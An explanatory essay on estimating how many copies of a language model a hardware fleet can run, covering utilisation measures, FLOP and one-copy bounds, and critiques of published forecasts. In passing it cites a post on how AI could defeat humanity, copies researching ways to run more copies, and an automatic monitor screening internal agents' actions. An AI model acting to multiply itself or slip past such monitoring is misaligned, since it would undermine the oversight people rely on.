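# Batching, utilisation and the number of AI model instances a hardware fleet can run

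## How a language model is run, and what utilisation means

AI companies run their trained language models on fleets of specialised chips. People who forecast the effects of AI often want to know how many copies of a model a fleet can run at once, and what each copy costs. They usually estimate the number of copies by dividing the operations per second that the fleet could perform at its peak by the number that one copy needs. The result is an upper limit, often far above the real number, because the calculation leaves out memory, the time it takes to move data, the speed that users expect and the hours when chips are idle.

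Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's newest chips could generate. The research institute's estimate uses Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot AI model that anyone can download, running on GB200 chips, which NVIDIA sells in racks of 72. It counts about 27,000 such racks sold by the end of 2025.

### Tokens, parameters and the two-operations rule

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that stay fixed once training ends. To produce a token, the chips run a forward pass, in which they use the weights to process the text so far, layer by layer, and calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The serving software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts another forward pass. An answer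 of 1,000 tokens therefore usually takes about 1,000 passes, as *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains.

In a forward pass, each weight in use contributes one multiplication and one addition per token. Hence the rule on which almost every estimate in this field rests:

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The rule counts only "active" parameters because some models don't use all their weights for every token. A dense model does. A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of weights, called experts, in most of its layers, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The Hugging Face model card *Kimi K2.6* lists 384 experts, of which each token uses eight, plus one that all tokens share. Only 32 billion of the model's 1 trillion parameters are active for any one token, so by the rule a token takes 64 billion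 operations, compared with 2 trillion in a dense model of the same size.

The design saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need any of the 384 experts, so all of them have to be kept in memory. Ma and Patterson (2026) write in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that mixture-of-experts designs let developers build much larger models for a modest rise in training cost, but that running these models takes more memory and more communication between chips.

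The two-operations rule also leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with every earlier one. The arithmetic for attention grows with the length of the text, so the rule works well for short texts but underestimates the total for long ones. Epoch AI counts two operations for each dimension of the vectors involved, in each attention head and each layer. Kimi K2.6 has 64 heads and 61 layers, with vectors of 128 dimensions on either side of the comparison, so attention requires about 2 million operations per earlier token. At a context of 8,000 tokens, that is 16 billion operations, which adds a quarter to the 64 billion given by the rule. While the model is generating, its compressed form of attention requires three to four times as much arithmetic, nearly as many operations as the weights.

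### Three numbers that describe a chip

The properties of a chip that matter here are its peak rate of operations per second, its memory capacity, and its memory bandwidth, which is the number of bytes per second it can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. The table gives figures for the GB200 from SemiAnalysis, a hardware analysis firm, and for its predecessor, the H100, from NVIDIA. The peak rates are halved, for a reason explained below. A petaFLOP/s is a million billion operations per second.

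| | H100 (SXM version) | GB200, one chip | GB200, rack of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 186 GB | 13.4 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Peak at 16 bits (petaFLOP/s) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 180 |
| Peak at 8 bits | 2.0 | 5 | 360 |
| Peak at 4 bits | none listed | 10 | 720 |

The halving matters to anyone who copies numbers from a product page. NVIDIA lists two 4-bit peaks for the rack, 1,440 and 720 petaFLOP/s. The higher one applies to "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips weights that are zero in a particular regular pattern, and language models as companies usually serve them do not have that pattern. For 8 and 16 bits the page gives the sparse figure alone. The H100 datasheet from NVIDIA puts the correction in a footnote: without sparsity, take half. A forecaster who misses it starts out too high by a factor of two. (The lower figure goes by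 the name "dense", which has nothing to do with dense models.)

Peak arithmetic has also grown much faster than bandwidth. Ma and Patterson find that between NVIDIA's 2012 and 2022 chips, 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold while bandwidth rose 17-fold. An estimate based only on peak arithmetic therefore relies on the part of the chip that has improved most.

Precision, the number of bits in which the chip holds each weight, shifts all three limits. A weight takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits, and is rounded more coarsely at each step down. Kimi K2.6's trillion weights fill 2,000 GB at 16 bits, which is more than ten GB200 chips can hold. At 4 bits they fill 500 GB, and three chips are enough for the weights alone. Fewer bytes also take less time to move. A rack at full bandwidth needs about 3.5 milliseconds to read the 16-bit version once and 0.9 milliseconds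 to read the 4-bit version. The chip's peak rate also doubles each time the number of bits is halved.

The chip multiplies weights by activations, which are the intermediate values that the model computes. It reaches its 4-bit peak only if both have 4 bits. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4*, the model card for a converted version, the original release combines 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. In that format, the model gets the full saving in memory and bandwidth, but the chip multiplies at the 16-bit rate, a quarter of the 4-bit peak. Epoch AI uses the 4-bit peak for the weights, which is the more generous choice.

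### One request from start to finish

Epoch AI's profile for general use is a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. A model processes such a request in two phases.

In *prefill*, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel. They can use each weight they fetch from memory for many tokens at once, so arithmetic usually limits the speed. For Kimi K2.6 on a full rack at its theoretical peak, the arithmetic for one request takes about 1 millisecond and reading the weights takes 0.9 milliseconds. The two times are close because the rack has to fetch a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them on each token. When the rack processes several requests together, the arithmetic takes longer but reading the weights does not, so arithmetic is clearly the limit.

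Prefill produces the *KV cache*, which stores, for every token so far, the keys and values that attention uses to process later tokens. Without it, the chips would have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. The cache stays in memory as long as the request runs, and it grows with the text.

The model then generates the output one token at a time, in a phase called *decode*, because each token depends on the one before. A decode step fetches every weight it uses from memory and, for a single request, performs only two operations with each. A GB200 could perform 1,250 4-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but that byte holds two 4-bit weights, so a single request needs only four operations.

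*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the ratio at about two operations per byte for 8-bit weights and attributes most of the time and cost of interactive serving to decode. The standard remedy is batching, which advances many requests in the same step so that they share each fetch of the weights. Companies also often run prefill and decode on different servers, as Ma and Patterson note, because the two phases suit very different hardware.

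### Streams, replicas and sessions

A *stream* is one sequence of tokens that the system is generating. A *replica* is one served copy of the weights and the hardware that runs it, and its *batch size* is the number of streams it advances in one step. A *session* is an open conversation or the task of an agent, a model that works through a job using tools such as a code editor. A session may be generating tokens, or waiting for a person to type or a program to finish. Its *duty cycle* is the share of time it occupies a stream.

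Suppose a rack runs one replica of Kimi K2.6 with a batch size of 300, and 1,000 programmers have sessions open with an average duty cycle of 30 percent, so that on average 300 streams are active at once. An engineer would count one instance. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, uses "instance" in this sense, for a group of one or more GPUs that serve the model together. Forecasters who write about instances or copies usually mean something like a worker, which here corresponds to a stream, so they would count 300. A reader who doesn't notice the difference can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

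Even the engineer's count of replicas depends on how many GPUs each replica is spread over. The launch command on the model card for the converted Kimi K2.6 uses four. At four GPUs per replica, the same rack would hold eighteen replicas instead of one.

*Throughput* is the total number of output tokens per second that a chip, rack or fleet produces across all its streams. *Stream speed* is the rate for a single stream. If each of the rack's 300 streams runs at 35 tokens per second, the rack's throughput is 10,500 tokens per second. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as roughly the slowest speed that users accept.

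### Three kinds of utilisation

*Arithmetic utilisation* is the number of useful operations per second divided by the chip's stated peak. It can be low even on a chip that is never idle, for the reason just given about decode, and a low value need not mean bad engineering. Erdil gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model running on a machine of H100s at 70 tokens per second per request and 15 percent utilisation, and points out that nobody can tell whether this is good or poor without a theory of the best attainable performance.

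*Load utilisation* is the number of tokens served divided by the number that the same hardware could serve at full load. It depends on demand, and even a well-tuned server may receive few requests at four in the morning. *Serving share* is the fraction of a fleet that its owner assigns to serving models to users, with the rest going to training and experiments. Epoch AI assumes a serving share of 100 percent in its estimate, which is suitable for estimating what the world's chips could do but would be misleading in a forecast of what one company's chips will do.

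NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, displays a different measure, which it calls "GPU utilisation". NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines this as the percentage of the last sample period, which lasts at most a second, during which at least one kernel was executing. A kernel is a program that runs on the chip, and it counts as executing even while it waits for memory.

For example, a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second and a bandwidth of 4 TB/s might serve a dense model of 20 billion parameters at 8 bits to a single user. Each decode step reads 20 GB, which takes 5 milliseconds, and performs 40 billion operations, which would take 0.04 milliseconds at peak. The chip completes 200 steps a second without a pause, so the monitor shows 100 percent, but arithmetic utilisation is only 0.8 percent. If 50 users share each step, and we ignore their KV caches,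 a step still takes 5 milliseconds. Throughput rises from 200 to 10,000 tokens per second and arithmetic utilisation rises to 40 percent, while the monitor still shows 100 percent.

Measurements on real hardware look much the same. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) served the dense model Llama 3.1 8B on one H100, with 512 tokens of input and 256 of output per request. The chip produced about 255 output tokens per second at one request per second, and 6,238 at saturation. Load utilisation at the lower rate was therefore about 4 percent, though Patil warns that the nvidia-smi reading can be high even then. If input tokens are counted too, the two-operations rule gives an arithmetic utilisation of roughly 1.5 percent at the lower rate and 36 percent at saturation, measured against half of NVIDIA's stated 16-bit peak for this version of the H100. Even at full load, with requests queueing,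 the chip left nearly two thirds of that halved peak unused, which a forecast corrected only for idle hours would miss.

### From chip rent to the price of a token

Throughput also settles the cost. If a chip rents for a known sum per hour, then

dollars per million output tokens = hourly rent × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × throughput)

Patil puts the chip's rent at $6.98 per hour. With the same chip and model, a million output tokens cost $0.31 at 6,238 tokens per second and $7.60 at 255. The ratio of the two prices, about 24, is one divided by the load utilisation. A copy running as one stream at ten tokens per second generates 36,000 tokens an hour, which cost about 1 cent at the lower price and 27 cents at the higher.

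The formula is exact, but its inputs are debatable. Patil's $6.98 is half the list price of a cloud machine with two H100s, which assumes that somebody else pays for the other half. An operator who rents the machine and uses only one chip pays double. Erdil assumes an H100 costs $2 per hour, and at that price the same saturated chip would produce a million tokens for 9 cents. The price per output token also includes the cost of prefill, because processing input tokens takes chip time but the throughput includes only output tokens. Patil's requests had two input tokens for each output token, whereas Epoch AI's general profile has eight, so a price per output token from one workload does not apply to the other.

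## The simple estimate and the two bounds it gives

Nearly every published count of AI copies comes from one division:

copies = fleet operations per second ÷ (operations per token × stream speed)

The simple estimate divides the operations per second the hardware can perform by the operations per second one stream uses. A model with 500 billion active parameters needs 1 trillion operations per token, at two operations per active parameter. At ten tokens per second, one stream uses 10 trillion operations per second. A fleet that performs 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second (a 3 followed by 18 zeros) could therefore run 300,000 streams, which forecasters would call 300,000 copies.

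Large claims depend on this division. According to *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a post on Cotra and Piper's blog Planned Obsolescence, a laboratory whose AI can fully replace its employees will be able to multiply its workforce by 100,000.

### Where the published counts come from

Most forecasters base their hardware figure on training, because a company that has just trained a model still has the chips and can use them to run it. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. He supposed that training a human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The same number of operations used in training would then run the system for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky describes this as several hundred million copies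 running for about a year each.

His result is an amount of work, so to get the number of copies running at once we also need to know how long the training took. If it took 100 days, the chips performed about 1.2 × 10²³ operations per second, enough to run 1.2 billion copies at once. Together, those copies would do the 300 million years of work in 100 days.

Forecasters disagree much more about how much compute one copy needs. Karnofsky's figure, which doesn't involve tokens, is a tenth of the central value in Bio Anchors, a report that estimates the compute needs of future AI partly from comparisons with the human brain. He chose inputs that suit AI arriving around 2036, and he says the report's central inputs would give a higher number of copies.

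Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, based his estimate on the size of an actual model. In the Future of Life Institute's 2023 podcast interview *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy*, he said that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing ten words per second. He expected 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used prices to estimate how many copies of a model could run. GPT-4 had become cheaper to use than GPT-3 was at its release, so he thought it reasonable to assume that the cost per token of the best models would stay about the same while the hardware grew. His estimate was many millions of copies, perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people.

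Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that the resources used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances" of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeats the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and says that it fits the cluster sizes projected for about 2027.

The next table shows how strongly the number of copies depends on the compute each copy needs. In every row, the hardware performs 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is Davidson's estimate for GPT-4's training chips, and each copy generates ten tokens per second.

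| How the forecaster sets the cost of one copy | Operations per second for one copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors' central value | 10¹⁵ | 3,000 |
| GPT-3's ratio of training cost to running cost | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 9,000 |
| Karnofsky's value | 10¹⁴ | 30,000 |
| GPT-4, at the size Davidson assumed | 10¹³ | 300,000 |
| Kimi K2.6, by the two-operations rule | 6.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.7 million |

The largest count is about 1,500 times the smallest, even though the hardware is the same. Some of the gap reflects disagreement about what a human-level system would need. The rest arises because the rows count different things. The brain-based values are meant to represent the compute needed for a whole worker, while the last two represent the compute a particular model needs to generate ten tokens per second. A worker may need more or fewer tokens than that.

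A forecaster can also start from measured throughput instead of counting operations. The saturated H100 in Patil's test produced 6,238 tokens per second from an 8-billion-parameter model, enough for about 620 streams at ten tokens per second. A considerable advantage of this figure is that it already includes the chip's inefficiencies. But the forecaster has to scale it to future models and chips that nobody can measure yet, and the usual assumption that throughput falls in proportion to model size is uncertain.

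### Why the size of the model drops out

Davidson's calculation starts from an estimate that GPT-4's training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or about 10⁷ seconds. Dividing the operations by the seconds gives the 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second used above. OpenAI had not published the model's size, so Davidson inferred it from the "Chinchilla" rule, a finding from DeepMind that a fixed amount of training computation produces the best model with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. This gives 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens.

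The size turns out not to matter. In training, each parameter takes about six operations per token: two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. So we have

operations per second in training = 6 × parameters × training tokens ÷ training seconds

operations per second for one stream = 2 × parameters × stream speed

and if we divide the first by the second, the parameters cancel:

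copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training seconds × stream speed)

Training on one token takes as many operations as generating three, so a run on 10 trillion tokens uses enough operations to generate 30 trillion. If the run lasts 10⁷ seconds and each instance generates ten tokens per second, the estimate is 300,000 instances. The parameter count also cancels for a mixture-of-experts model, because the operations for training and generation both depend on the active parameters.

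Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, noticed nearly the same thing. He calculated that the compute used to train GPT-3 was enough for 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes, three times the 300 billion tokens in its training run. He estimates that humans think at 380 words per minute, and at that speed the forward passes amount to about 3,400 years of work. He notes that the ratio of training compute to the compute for one forward pass is roughly proportional to the size of the dataset.

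Two mistakes are easy to make when repeating Davidson's calculation. The first is to mix old and new estimates of GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which over 115 days gives 2 × 10¹⁸ per second, while the figure of 3 × 10¹⁸ comes from the older estimate. The second is to lower the training compute but keep the same model size and amount of data. Under the Chinchilla rule, both shrink too, so the count falls only to about 245,000.

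The other mistake is to use two operations per parameter per token for training, when that is the figure for running a model and training takes six. With 3 × 10²⁵ operations and 20 tokens per parameter, a factor of two gives a model of 870 billion parameters and a count of about 174,000. A factor of six gives the 500 billion parameters that Davidson used.

Davidson speaks of ten words per second in the interview, but the figure of 300,000 copies is for ten tokens per second. A token is about three quarters of a word, so ten words per second would give 225,000 copies.

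These corrections matter less than the forecasts' dependence on training data. Davidson assumed that each new generation of GPT would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data, but only the extra data increases the number of copies. His forecast of 30 million copies of GPT-6 therefore requires training on 10¹⁵ tokens in 115 days, a hundred times the 10 trillion tokens he assumed for GPT-4 in the same time. If a company can't find or make that much useful data, and uses its extra computing power for a larger model or a longer run instead, the forecast will be wrong even if the company buys every chip Davidson expected.

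Steinhardt gets a lower number than Davidson and guesses that this is the main reason, since he expects natural text to run short. He forecasts that the compute used to train a 2030 model will be enough for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. If the training run lasts 1.2 years, that is 1.5 million copies working at once. His central forecast corresponds to a training run on about 160 trillion tokens, by the cancellation formula.

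We can check Amodei's claim in the same way. If human speed is ten tokens per second and training takes 10⁷ seconds, the chips can run one million instances at ten times human speed only if they trained the model on about 330 trillion tokens. A hundred times human speed would require ten times as many. Aschenbrenner puts a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens per minute, which lowers the requirement for a million instances at ten times human speed to 56 trillion tokens. So the claim isn't absurd, but whether it holds depends heavily on what counts as human speed.

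It may also hold simply because the company has more chips than its final training run would suggest. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that OpenAI put its effort for GPT-5 into post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. The final run took fewer operations than GPT-4.5's, so Davidson's method would give a smaller fleet. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development probably took more computing in total, including experiments.

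Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. Generating the answers is decode, so six operations per parameter per token doesn't describe the whole training run. For recent models, it is safer to count the chips directly.

### What the estimate takes over from training

Davidson's hardware figure is the useful operations in a training run divided by the run's length, so it measures the rate the chips achieved, which was lower than their stated peak. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts on AI hardware, Nesov assumes an arithmetic utilisation of 40 percent in training at 16 bits. If this was true of GPT-4, the chips had a peak of about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and an estimate based on that peak would have been 750,000 copies.

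The figure of 300,000 already includes a correction for utilisation, but the correction is for training, where the chips process huge batches of text in parallel, much as they do in prefill. The estimate is right only if decode reaches the same utilisation, and nothing in the calculation supports this. In Patil's test, the output tokens, which are the relevant ones for counting copies, used only 12 percent of the saturated H100's peak. Total utilisation was 36 percent, close to Nesov's 40, but two thirds of the tokens were input.

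Steinhardt calls a count of this type a lower bound because the organisation may buy or rent more chips after training. He estimates very roughly that GPT-4's training used 0.01 percent of the world's computing resources, and he thinks an organisation with strong reasons could run about ten times as many copies as its training chips allow. This is a good argument that the organisation could use more chips, but it doesn't make the count a lower bound for a fixed set of chips. If serving uses the chips less efficiently than training did, the same chips will run fewer copies than estimated. Davidson's number is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. To get bounds, we need to start from a known set of chips and state what we leave out.

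### The running example

The example for the remaining calculations is the one in Epoch AI's estimate: Kimi K2.6 on racks of 72 GB200 chips.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters, total and active | 1 trillion and 32 billion |
| Size of the weights at 4 bits | 500 GB |
| Peak arithmetic of a rack at 4 bits | 720 petaFLOP/s |
| Memory of a rack | 13.4 TB |
| Memory bandwidth of a rack | 576 TB/s |
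| Minimum stream speed | 35 tokens per second |
| Standard request | 8,000 input tokens, 1,000 output tokens |
| KV cache at 8 bits, per token of text | about 35 KB |
| Racks sold by the end of 2025 | 27,000 |

Epoch AI also models two longer requests to represent the work of agents. One has 25,000 input tokens and the other 128,000, and both have 1,000 output tokens. The 27,000 racks contain about 1.9 million chips, which are only part of the world's supply. The GB200 and the newer GB300 together made up roughly 40 percent of that supply, measured in operations per second.

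The choice of model matters more than any other line in the table. Kimi K2.6 is useful because Moonshot AI published its dimensions, which companies with closed models rarely do. In May 2026, Epoch AI rated it close to GPT-5, a model from August 2025, in capability and eight points below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's own index. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI infers from the two prices and a guess at the profit margins that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5. Instance counts for Kimi K2.6 are therefore probably too high for the largest closed models, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

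### The FLOP bound

The *FLOP bound* is the simple division with the chips' stated peak on top. (FLOP is short for floating-point operation, the type of arithmetic that the chips perform.) One stream of Kimi K2.6 needs 64 billion operations per token and 35 tokens per second, or 2.24 trillion operations per second. A rack performs 720,000 trillion at its peak, so

FLOP bound = 720,000 ÷ 2.24 ≈ 321,000 streams per rack

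For all 27,000 racks, the bound is 8.7 billion streams, more than one for every person alive. A forecaster can calculate it with simple arithmetic from a product page and a parameter count.

Mistakenly using the total of 1 trillion parameters would give about 10,300 streams per rack, which is too low by a factor of 31. For mixture-of-experts models, this mistake can make the estimated upper limit lower than what the hardware could do.

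Counting the arithmetic more carefully removes some of the excess. If the chips multiply at the 16-bit rate, as they would with the original release of the model, the bound falls to about 80,000. If we keep the 4-bit rate for the weights but include attention, which Epoch AI assumes runs at 8 bits, the bound is roughly 110,000 to 130,000 at a context of 8,000 tokens.

Input tokens have a larger effect. The standard request has eight input tokens for each output token, so it takes nine times the arithmetic that the simple division counts. Correcting for this alone reduces the estimate from 321,000 to about 36,000. The corrected estimate still assumes perfect chips and ignores memory and bandwidth. For longer requests, the simple division omits an even larger share of the work.

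### The one-copy bound

The *one-copy bound* is the count we get by giving every stream its own copy of the weights. A rack has 13.4 TB of memory and a copy takes 500 GB, so

one-copy bound = 13,400 ÷ 500 ≈ 26 streams per rack

or about 700,000 for all the racks. The division gives 26.8, but a fraction of a copy is no use to anyone.

Each stream also needs memory for its KV cache. The 26 copies fill 13 TB and leave about 15 GB per stream, enough for about 440,000 tokens. Kimi K2.6 accepts at most about 256,000 tokens, so the bound of 26 holds at any text length the model accepts, if we ignore the memory that the serving software uses.

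Bandwidth doesn't lower the number either, so the one-copy bound for this rack depends only on memory capacity. Fetching all 26 copies in full at every decode step would take about 23 milliseconds, which allows 44 steps per second, more than the required 35. A lone stream could run much faster, because it needs only the experts that the router selects.

People count replicas, or copies of the weights, without realising it when they divide the number of chips in a fleet by the number a model needs. In a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader imagines a future GPT-7 that takes 100 million GPUs to train but fewer than 100 to run, and concludes that the training hardware could run "millions of GPT-7s". Dividing 100 million by 100 gives a million replicas. If each served 300 streams, together they would serve 300 million. The reader is arguing that the number of copies would be very large,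 so counting replicas instead of streams understates the reader's own case.

The underlying mistake is to confuse the speed of one stream with the hardware's total throughput. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives the example of a model that takes about 20 milliseconds per token. Each stream gets at most about 50 tokens per second, but the hardware can process many other requests during the same 20 milliseconds. A forecaster who treats 50 tokens per second as the hardware's capacity is in effect assuming a batch size of one.

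With 26 streams at 35 tokens per second, the rack would use less than 0.01% of its peak arithmetic capacity. Unlike the FLOP bound, the one-copy bound is a minimum, because a rack that can hold 26 separate copies of the model can serve at least 26 streams, provided the software works and there is enough demand. Sharing the weights between streams can only increase that number.

The one-copy bound and the FLOP bound differ by a factor of about 12,000. For the fleet, the range is 700,000 to 8.7 billion streams, which is too wide to answer most of the questions that lead people to make the estimate. More memory raises only the one-copy bound, and faster arithmetic raises only the FLOP bound. Halving the number of active parameters while keeping the total fixed doubles the FLOP bound but does not change the one-copy bound.

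### When the FLOP bound is really an upper bound

The FLOP bound is a true ceiling only if the model, the precision and the number of tokens the chips must process are all fixed. No software improvement can then get past it, because the chips can't exceed their peak FLOP rate.

Speculative decoding can bring a rack closer to the FLOP bound but can't take it beyond. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI finds that this can roughly triple decode throughput at a given batch size, but only while bandwidth is the bottleneck. The large model still performs two operations per active parameter for each token it checks, including those it rejects.

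Reused prompts, by contrast, change how many tokens need processing. Many requests begin with text that the chips have already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation or a company's standing instructions. If the server has kept the KV cache for that text, it can skip most of the prefill. In an estimate of programmers' token use, Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of input tokens come from such a cache. With that share, a standard request has only 1.6 new input tokens per output token, and the bound that includes input rises from 36,000 to about 124,000 streams. A forecaster who assumed that every copy processes its full prompt could therefore calculate a maximum that a real fleet exceeds. Prompt reuse does not affect the figure of 321,000, because that figure leaves out input processing.

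Because the bound limits only streams, comparing it with a number of users or agents is misleading when some sessions are waiting. At a duty cycle of 30 percent, 321,000 streams would support about 1.07 million open sessions. A company could therefore truthfully report more "running agents" than the FLOP bound seems to allow, without any chip exceeding its peak.

The last way to exceed the bound is to change the model. A model with a tenth of the active parameters has ten times the bound, so a forecast based on the compute a copy needs today can turn out too low if developers later get the same ability from a smaller model. Steinhardt expects developers to distil large models for special tasks, which means training smaller models to imitate them. Karnofsky thinks that early copies would research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He also allows that a company might choose fewer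 copies of a larger model or more copies of a smaller one, and his claim is about the total work the copies could do.

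## Decide what counts as one instance

The FLOP bound and the one-copy bound both count streams, but people who talk about instances often mean something else. The rack that served 1,000 open sessions with 300 streams ran 1,000 instances if we count sessions and 300 if we count streams. We could also count the people who would have to work at once to match its 10,500 tokens per second. That number could be anywhere from about 800 to 9,000, depending on how many tokens per second we treat as equal to one person's work.

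A forecaster has to choose a unit before calculating the number of instances. Streams at a stated speed are the right unit for questions about hardware and cost, because each stream takes up memory and bandwidth. Open sessions are better for questions about supervision, such as how many agents a security team has to watch. Forecasts of economic growth or the pace of research need worker equivalents, which are by far the hardest to estimate.

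### From requests to streams

A company that serves a model usually knows how many requests arrive per second. Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, converts that rate into the number of requests running at once:

number in progress = arrival rate × average time each one takes

If ten people enter a shop every minute and stay for five minutes on average, the shop has 50 people in it on average. This relationship, called Little's law, holds however irregular the arrivals are, provided we average over a long period and the number of people in the shop doesn't grow without limit.

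Suppose a company receives 500 requests per second and each needs 1,000 output tokens. At 35 tokens per second, each answer takes 28.6 seconds to generate, so about 14,300 streams are in progress at once. If the company doubles the stream speed to 70 tokens per second, each answer takes half as long and the number of streams falls to about 7,100. A forecaster who counts each stream as a copy would conclude that the company now runs half as many copies, even though it does the same work and its users wait less. A stream count therefore means very little without a speed. Amodei does give a speed for his "millions of instances", but as a range that spans a factor of ten.

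Little's law uses the mean time, but published figures are often medians. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The median turn, meaning a stretch of work without human intervention, lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Suppose that 99 percent of turns last 45 seconds and 1 percent last half an hour. The mean is then about 63 seconds, and the long turns make up 29 percent of those in progress at any moment. Using the median in Little's law would undercount the running agents by more than a quarter.

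### Sessions and the duty cycle

Suppose a coding agent generates for 30 seconds, then waits 70 seconds while tests run, and repeats this all day. Its duty cycle is 30 percent, so one stream slot can serve 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, such sessions. The waiting sessions still use resources, since the server has to keep each one's KV cache or rebuild it later.

This sharing works well only in large groups. If ten sessions share three slots and wait independently of one another, more than three will be ready to generate at once about 35 percent of the time. With 1,000 sessions, 330 slots are enough about 98 percent of the time.

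The duty cycle also depends on the stream speed. If the company doubles the speed, the agent generates for 15 seconds, but the tests still take 70. The duty cycle falls to 18 percent, and a slot can serve 5.7 sessions. Each round now takes 85 seconds instead of 100, so the agent completes only 18 percent more rounds per hour. Even if generation were instantaneous, the agent would be only 43 percent faster. Forecasts leave out the time that tools take when they assume that agents work at ten times human speed because their tokens arrive ten times faster.

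Token counts give a rough idea of how much of their time real agents spend waiting. The turn lengths for Claude Code can't be used for this, because a turn includes both generating and waiting for tools. Milkweed's newsletter post *Compute as People* quotes a paper on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks in machine learning, in which agents used about 499,000 output tokens in each eight-hour run, an average of 17 per second. If an agent ran as one stream at 35 tokens per second, it was generating for about half of the run, and at 70 tokens per second for about a quarter. The calculation ignores prefill, and it would be wrong for agents that run several streams at once. This evidence makes a duty cycle of 30 percent at least plausible, but the figure is still an illustration.

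The same agents read about 29 million input tokens per run, or 58 for each token they wrote. Much of this was probably text the agents sent again at every step. The paper notes that better prompt caching could have made the runs much cheaper.

### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a count of the agents it runs and is meant to show outsiders how far AI is building its own successors. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action, analysing more than a billion decisions that month and blocking about one in 47,000.

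Mint and Soni don't define "agent" in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. They are most likely counting sessions, because people would ordinarily say that an agent waiting for a test to finish is still working. We can partly check this with Little's law. A billion decisions in August, which has about 2.7 million seconds, is about 370 per second. If the 30,000 agents made all of them, each agent made one decision roughly every 80 seconds. An agent generating continuously at 35 tokens per second would write 2,800 tokens in that time. That is plausible for a model that reasons at length before it acts, but a much shorter text followed by a long wait is also plausible, and we can't distinguish the two with this calculation.

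If the 30,000 are sessions with a duty cycle of 30 percent, they occupy about 9,000 streams. A forecaster who counted each session as a stream would overestimate the hardware running them by a factor of more than three. We also can't infer from the figure how many agents Anthropic could run, because it covers one platform and depends on how much work the staff chose to hand over.

Reading the figure as 30,000 workers would be a worse mistake. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the total staff of the frontier AI companies at around 10,000. If each agent did the work of one employee, one Anthropic platform would have supplied about three times as much labour as all those companies' staff did a year earlier. Anthropic itself claims far less, rating Claude as leading 26 percent of its AI research and development, with humans supervising.

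Converting sessions into workers properly requires an estimate of how long a person would have needed for each piece of work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested a way to estimate this in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). It had a language model read records of coding sessions and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. For 34 sessions METR also had estimates from its staff, and on average the model came within a factor of two to three of them, with some larger misses. That is fairly good agreement for such a hard judgement, but even a company with a full record of every session should expect considerable error in its count of workers, and forecasters outside the company don't have those records.

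### How many tokens per second is a person worth?

Without such records, forecasters usually compare the tokens an AI generates with the words a person types, reads or thinks. The table applies five of these comparisons to the rack that generates 10,500 tokens per second, with a token counted as three quarters of a word.

| What counts as a person's output | Tokens per second | People matched by one rack |
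|---|---|---|
| Typing, at 52 words per minute | 1.16 | 9,100 |
| Inner monologue, by Aschenbrenner's figure | 1.67 | 6,300 |
| Reading, at 238 words per minute | 5.3 | 2,000 |
| Thinking, by Steinhardt's figure of 380 words per minute | 8.4 | 1,200 |
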